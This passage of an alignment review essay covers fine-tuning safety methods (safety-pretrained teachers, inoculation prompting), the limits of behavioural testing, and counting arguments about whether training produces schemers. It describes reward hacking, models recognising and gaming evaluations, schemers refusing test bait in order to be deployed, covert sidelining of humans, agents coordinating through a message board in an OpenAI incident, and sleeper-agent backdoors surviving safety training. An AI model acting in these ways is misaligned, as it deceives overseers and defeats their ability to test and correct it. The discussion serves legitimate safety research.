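| SafeLM teacher, student's responses | 1.70% | 11.57% | 9.87 |
| **Llama-3-8B:** ordinary post-training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 16.19 |
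| SafeLM teacher, student's responses | 0.44% | 11.86% | 11.42 |

Before the mathematics training, all four SmolLM2 students looked safe, and the one trained on the teacher's responses looked almost as safe as the best. Only the student trained on its own responses with a safety-pretrained teacher stayed safe afterwards. The student trained on the teacher's responses also used a different form of the loss, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. The student that stayed safe scored 48.2% on the ability tests, which suggests that SafeLM's safety isn't just a result of its low ability.

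Llama models and SafeLM split text into tokens differently, so Shang and colleagues had to match groups of tokens that cover the same stretch of text. When they skipped this step, the smaller Llama student fulfilled 23.58% of harmful requests, more than after ordinary post-training.

The recipe carried over to another model family, but its measured effect was smaller. Compared with ordinary post-training, it reduced the rise in harmful compliance by 57% for SmolLM2, 46% for the smaller Llama and 29% for the larger one. Two Llama models are too few to tell whether the benefit keeps falling with size. The SmolLM2 student's advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later fine-tuning data were harmful, whereas SafeLM remained much safer.

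The approach can also protect models that work with images. Shang and colleagues used the text-only SafeLM to teach a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that reads both text and images. After fine-tuning on science questions, the student fulfilled 8.82% of harmful requests, compared with 33.26% for a version with ordinary safety training. They also replaced SafeLM with a teacher whose pretraining data left out hazardous biology. Later mathematics training raised that student's score on hazardous biology by 0.65 points, compared with 8.18 points when a standard method had been used to remove the knowledge from a finished model.

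### From small models to frontier ones

Of these methods, only inoculation prompting has a record of use in frontier models. Riché and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. The misalignment came from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task. Africa and Holmes add that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

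For small models, Wichers and colleagues got the best results from instructions that described the exact misbehaviour, such as writing code that passes only the visible test. But general instructions worked well in Anthropic's larger-scale reinforcement learning. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the small-model study, suspects that this is because the model trained on its own answers. A model that writes its answers under a general instruction mostly misbehaves in ways the instruction already makes likely, while answers from another source may contain misbehaviour that the instruction wouldn't bring out. However, reinforcement learning adds a risk, because an instruction that permits cheating can lead the model to try cheating more often.

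The protection is more reliable in some runs than in others. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model for risky advice, misalignment also appeared without the inoculation prompt in at least one run.

In one comparison, the measured effect carried over between models. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three base models with 6.9 billion weights each, two of which had gone through pretraining meant to improve alignment. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. But the models were the same size and started with similar rates, so this was an easier test than moving to a much larger model.

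The last two methods in the table come from the work on narrow fine-tuning.

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Models tested | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait, and a prompt that elicits it in this model | Many, from Gemma 2B to GPT-4.1 and Claude | Related prompts revive the trait; unreliable for sycophancy and for traits that a prompt can't elicit |
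| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the trait alone; access to the weights | Models from five families, 7 to 70 billion weights | Can weaken desired traits |
| Inoculation midtraining | Likely kinds of misbehaviour; an amount of data tuned to the model | Three sizes of Nemotron | No consistent benefit at 30 billion weights; related words revive the trait |
| Removable new token | Paired answers with and without the trait; access to the weights | Three models, 27 to 32 billion weights | Sycophancy and harassment; loss of a desired trait in OLMo |
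| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions for the trait, identified in each model | Models from five families | Worse average trade-off than adapters |
| Preventative steering | A direction for the trait, calculated for each model | Models from several families | Strong steering can block harmless traits |
| Safety pretraining | Control over pretraining, but not the later task | SafeLM, 1.7 billion weights | Low general ability |
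| Distillation from a safety-pretrained teacher | The teacher's probabilities and safety prompts; a way to match tokens | Three language models up to 8 billion weights, and one that reads images | Heavily harmful fine-tuning; smaller benefit in another family |
| Early stopping | A test for the side effect at every checkpoint | Five open models that insecure code had misaligned; 12 on medical advice | Medical advice; hostile prompts can reveal hidden misalignment |
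| Updating only later layers | Which layers to train; access to the weights | Five models, 7 to 14 billion weights | Sycophancy; little benefit when the model has learned the behaviour only weakly |

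## Can testing and correction replace a theory of the learner?

Developers found inoculation prompting and most other safety methods by trying them on a few models, and they have to retest them on every new model. Researchers disagree about whether this approach will be enough for powerful AI.

### The argument that developers must understand training

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing and correction can't replace a theory of the learner. Developers align models by shaping the training data, which influence a model's internal structure. That structure determines how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Two models can do equally well on every test and still have different structures, so good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. They conclude that developers must understand how data produce structure and how structure produces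 behaviour.

They also give reasons to expect bad structures. Even if a developer writes a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one way of behaving, a model could still learn a simpler rule that complies with most of those pages, as singular learning theory allows. Companies often compress finished models to run them on phones or robots, which trades some accuracy for simplicity and could push a model further towards such a rule. The data may also contain strong patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. For example, gaining resources helps with almost any goal, so a model may learn to seek them whatever its goal is. Or it may learn that people make worse decisions than it does and sideline them without openly contradicting anyone, which a test for disobedience wouldn't detect.

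The claim that developers need more than behavioural tests is well supported. Yang and Park's pretraining runs, for instance, had similar losses yet generalised very differently after fine-tuning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want progress on both reading the structure of models and shaping it through data, but their argument doesn't show that developers need a theory of the learner. If researchers could reliably read the structure of a finished model, they could train several models, inspect each one and discard the bad ones, without knowing how the data had produced any of them.

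They answer two objections. One is that alignment can advance without a theory of the learner, as machine learning has so far. They reply that steam engine accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and that nuclear power stations could never have run safely without nuclear physics. But an engineer can test a boiler above its working pressure without knowing exactly how the metal fails, so the comparison applies to AI only if developers have no equivalent test that is harsher than anything the model will encounter in use.

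The other objection is that this understanding is out of reach, so researchers should work on safeguards and policy instead. Those who want it reply by pointing to sparse autoencoders, which have found interpretable features in large models, and to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about how inaccessible the inside of a star seems. They also admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable. If it is, and they are right about the limits of tests, testing would still be insufficient and nobody could vouch for a powerful model.

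### What feedback can do without a theory

Developers tend to favour measurement. In 2026, OpenAI described problems it had found while using an unreleased model internally. Dean Ball wrote on the company's behalf that the solution lay in careful measurement and monitoring, transparency and "an engineering mentality", according to *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

The best argument for this approach is that feedback works even when the person using it has a poor model of the system. Suppose a model refuses 75% of harmful requests and its developer wants 95%. The developer believes that every 1,000 extra training examples add 10 percentage points, so they add 2,000. In fact 1,000 examples add only 5 points, and refusals rise to 85%. A developer who relied on the forecast would stop there. One who tests the model adds 1,000 more examples and gets 90%, then adds 500 and gets 92.5%. Each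 round multiplies the remaining gap by

1 − (true effect ÷ assumed effect)

which is ½ in this case. The gap keeps shrinking as long as the true effect has the expected direction and is less than twice the expected size. Real models don't respond this evenly, but the example shows how little the developer has to know. Even a mistake about the direction may cost only one round, since the next test shows that the model got worse, as it did when researchers removed the wrong internal direction from an OLMo model.

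Correction also has a good record. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Zack Davis describes the experiment in a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), and points out that the agent learned the intended rule even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those few extra episodes. Davis adds that chat assistants follow instructions in other languages even when they learned to follow instructions from English examples.

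When finished AI products generalise well, it is partly because developers corrected the training data earlier. Their record is therefore strong evidence that correction works on faults people can see, but weaker evidence that training naturally tends towards what people want.

### What testing costs

If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the probability that n independent samples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer therefore needs about 3/p samples with no failures to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence.

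| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Failures at this rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

Short answers are quick to sample, but agents now work on tasks that take hours. Sampling an eight-hour task 3,000 times takes 24,000 hours of running time, and a person or an automated judge has to assess every sample. If the judge misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many samples.

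Checking that a correction has worked takes even more samples. Suppose a change to the training data has cut a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The developer needs about 4,700 samples from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance.

Repeating the training costs far more than repeating a test. In Yang and Park's experiment, 5.4% of the pretraining runs generalised well. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 43% chance of including a good one, and a developer would need 54 runs for a 95% chance. The developer would also need the right out-of-domain test to identify a good run. The 5.4% figure comes from an artificial task and may not apply to large language models. But even if the share of good runs were much higher, a company that can afford only one or two full pretraining runs would still have a substantial chance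 of getting no good ones.

### When correction fails

The 3/p rule holds only for situations like those in the sample. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that running a network on many examples is a poor way to estimate rare risks, predict behaviour on new kinds of input, or notice that the network gives an answer for an unexpected reason. The paper proposes *heuristic arguments*, which are less certain than proofs and open to revision. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the disaster happens once in 100 million uses, and confirming that by sampling would take 300 million uses without a disaster. The estimated risk would rise if someone found that the same prompts defeat both safeguards. Such an argument requires knowledge of the finished model, but not a theory of how training produced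 it.

Faults can also develop in settings that the tests left out. A 2026 technical report from OpenAI describes an incident involving many agents. Some models that already tended to exploit flaws in their rewards were given impossible tasks, found a message board and began to communicate there. The agents soon divided up the work and traded tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A critic argued that the monitoring OpenAI applies to its production traffic would have caught the problem. If so, the incident shows a failure to use available checks more than a limit on what checks can catch. But testing each agent alone would probably not have revealed what the agents did together.

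Passing a test is weaker evidence if the developer kept changing the model until it passed. Suppose every version fails 1% of the time, and passing requires 300 samples without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 63%. Testing the chosen version on fresh samples would solve this problem.

Fresh samples don't help if the model has learned to do well on that kind of test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training and testing favour some motives over others, warns that developers who keep finding bad behaviour may end up training against something close to their own evaluations. The model may then learn to behave well specifically in evaluations, or to recognise them. The essay suggests this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

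Correction may even favour the most dangerous models. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training and testing to gain influence it can later use for other ends. Suppose developers test models by offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward will accept and fail the test, while a competent schemer will refuse so that it gets deployed. If the developers reject every model that fails, they remove the reward-seekers and keep the competent schemers. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

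Developers can correct a model after it mislabels photographs, but some errors would do too much harm to allow even once. Developers can test for those errors in simulations or smaller models, but they then have to forecast whether behaviour in the simulation will carry over to the real world, or whether a pattern measured in small models will hold in a large one.

### Counting arguments for deceptive AI

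Behavioural tests are weakest against schemers, so it matters a great deal how likely training is to produce one. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considers an argument based on counting the kinds of model that do well in training. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it gain power for later, whereas other models need fairly specific goals. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which scheming merely deserves substantial probability until someone explains why training would avoid it.

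Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the argument. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. By the same logic, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise. They do the count for a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that still fit the data has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions are right on even half of the remaining problems, yet real networks do learn to add.

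Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The 2026 essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem with this rule. The paradox concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick the line's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random from the whole circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we know how the line is chosen. For AI, the corresponding process is training, so a counting argument needs an account of the learner's inductive bias. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise calls counting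 arguments invalid unless they are grounded in what neural networks tend to learn.

Defenders of the argument reply that the parody counts the wrong things. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. If a general rule for addition takes up 20 bits of a 100-bit computer program, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ such programs contain the rule. A program that stores the training answers one by one might have to fix 60 bits, which leaves 2⁴⁰ programs, whatever they do on other problems. If we count programs instead of functions, we should therefore expect learners to generalise. Neural networks are similar, since simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights.

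The same method gives no clear answer about goals. Suppose that specifying helpfulness as a goal takes 30 bits. A schemer doesn't need those bits because almost any goal will do, but it needs extra machinery to work out that it should act helpful. If that machinery takes 10 bits, schemers outnumber helpful models by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If it takes 50, helpful models outnumber schemers by the same factor. Byrnes argues that a powerful AI will be able to plan and deceive anyway, so the machinery adds few bits. That would also explain why the game agent is weak evidence here, since it couldn't have schemed. But a model pretrained on human text already represents helpfulness in some form, so making it the goal may take few extra bits too. Both numbers of bits depend on the learner, and neither side has measured them.

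Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming, and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is partly because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees subtle signs that it could succeed. But this tendency can't be very strong, because some inoculated GPT-4.1 models behaved well by default and badly when the system prompt contained a related phrase. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network stores a goal in a separate place, with its other abilities ready to serve any goal put there. They expect a collection of habits that different situations trigger. If they are right, counting possible goals makes little sense, but some of the habits could still be harmful.

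Another critic pointed out that overfitting used to be a serious problem, which researchers overcame by noticing it and developing techniques against it. The parody therefore relies on a case where correction worked, and correction might not work with models that hide their faults.

In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a defender of counting argued that, of all the possible weight settings for an enormous network, very few of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The essay's author replied that most possible sets of DNA for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. A strong selection process can make an outcome common even when few of the possibilities lead to it. The author conceded that counting provides some evidence, which gets weaker the less the count resembles actual training.

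Measurements could replace some of this reasoning. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely randomly drawn weights are to land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays almost the same. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the probability was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on other images. Its region was smaller than an ordinary classifier's, even when they measured both regions using training images that the two classified equally well. This fits the view that functions that generalise badly occupy a smaller share of the possible weights, although Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

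Researchers could make the same comparison between an honest model and a schemer that behave alike in training. If the schemer's region were larger, that would support the counting argument, but researchers would also have to show that training reaches regions roughly in proportion to their size. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of that claim is probably false.

The most direct evidence would come from training many capable models and counting the schemers. Confirming that the rate is no higher than the 0.1% suggested by Belrose and Pope's estimate would take about 3,000 independent training runs without a schemer, plus a test that schemers can't pass. Finding a few clear cases that nobody had planted would take much less work and would refute the low estimate. The existing evidence is indirect. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers trained models to behave badly when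 they saw a trigger. Safety training removed deceptive reasoning from the small models but not from the large ones. This suggests that large models can keep deceptive reasoning through later training, but it doesn't show how often they would develop it on their own.

### Do parents understand how children learn?

In a dispute on an alignment forum, one writer argued that parents can raise children with good values because they understand children's inductive biases well. Parents know, for example, that certain nudges early in life help a child avoid heavy drug use later, so they don't need to design a childhood in which every reward would be safe to pursue without limit. The writer concluded that AI developers should likewise study how rewards given at each stage of training shape the resulting model.

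A critic argued that children often turn out like their parents even when nobody tries to teach them values, because they inherit their parents' genes, grow up in similar surroundings and copy adults who are ignoring them. The critic guessed that if someone paid parents to raise children who love playing the piano, about 35% of the children would love it, compared with 3% without the payment. If that guess is right, deliberate teaching would have a clear effect but still fail most of the time.

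A defender of the analogy between parenting and AI training replied that knowledge of inductive biases doesn't feel like a theory. For example, a father who sees his son scowl while agreeing to clean his room can predict that the boy will stop when nobody is there to reward or punish him. The defender eventually accepted that deliberate parenting might not be the main factor, but noted that AI developers also control what corresponds to a child's inborn reward system.

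Adoption studies could separate some of these influences. If genes are the main influence, adopted children's values should resemble those of their biological parents more than those of their adoptive parents. These studies wouldn't separate deliberate teaching from everything else in a home, so researchers would also need to teach some randomly chosen parents to predict their children's reactions better, and see whether those parents pass on their values more reliably than other parents.

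Parents can often predict a child's reaction by imagining their own, because they were once children and have the same kind of brain. Developers have to get their intuitions from earlier training runs, though they can also copy a model and train it in a hundred different ways, which no parent can do with a child. One could test those intuitions by asking experienced developers and newcomers to predict how a model will generalise from a given dataset before anyone trains it. If the experienced developers did better on familiar model families but not on a new architecture, their skill would consist of regularities learned from particular models, and they would have to start learning again whenever the learner changed.
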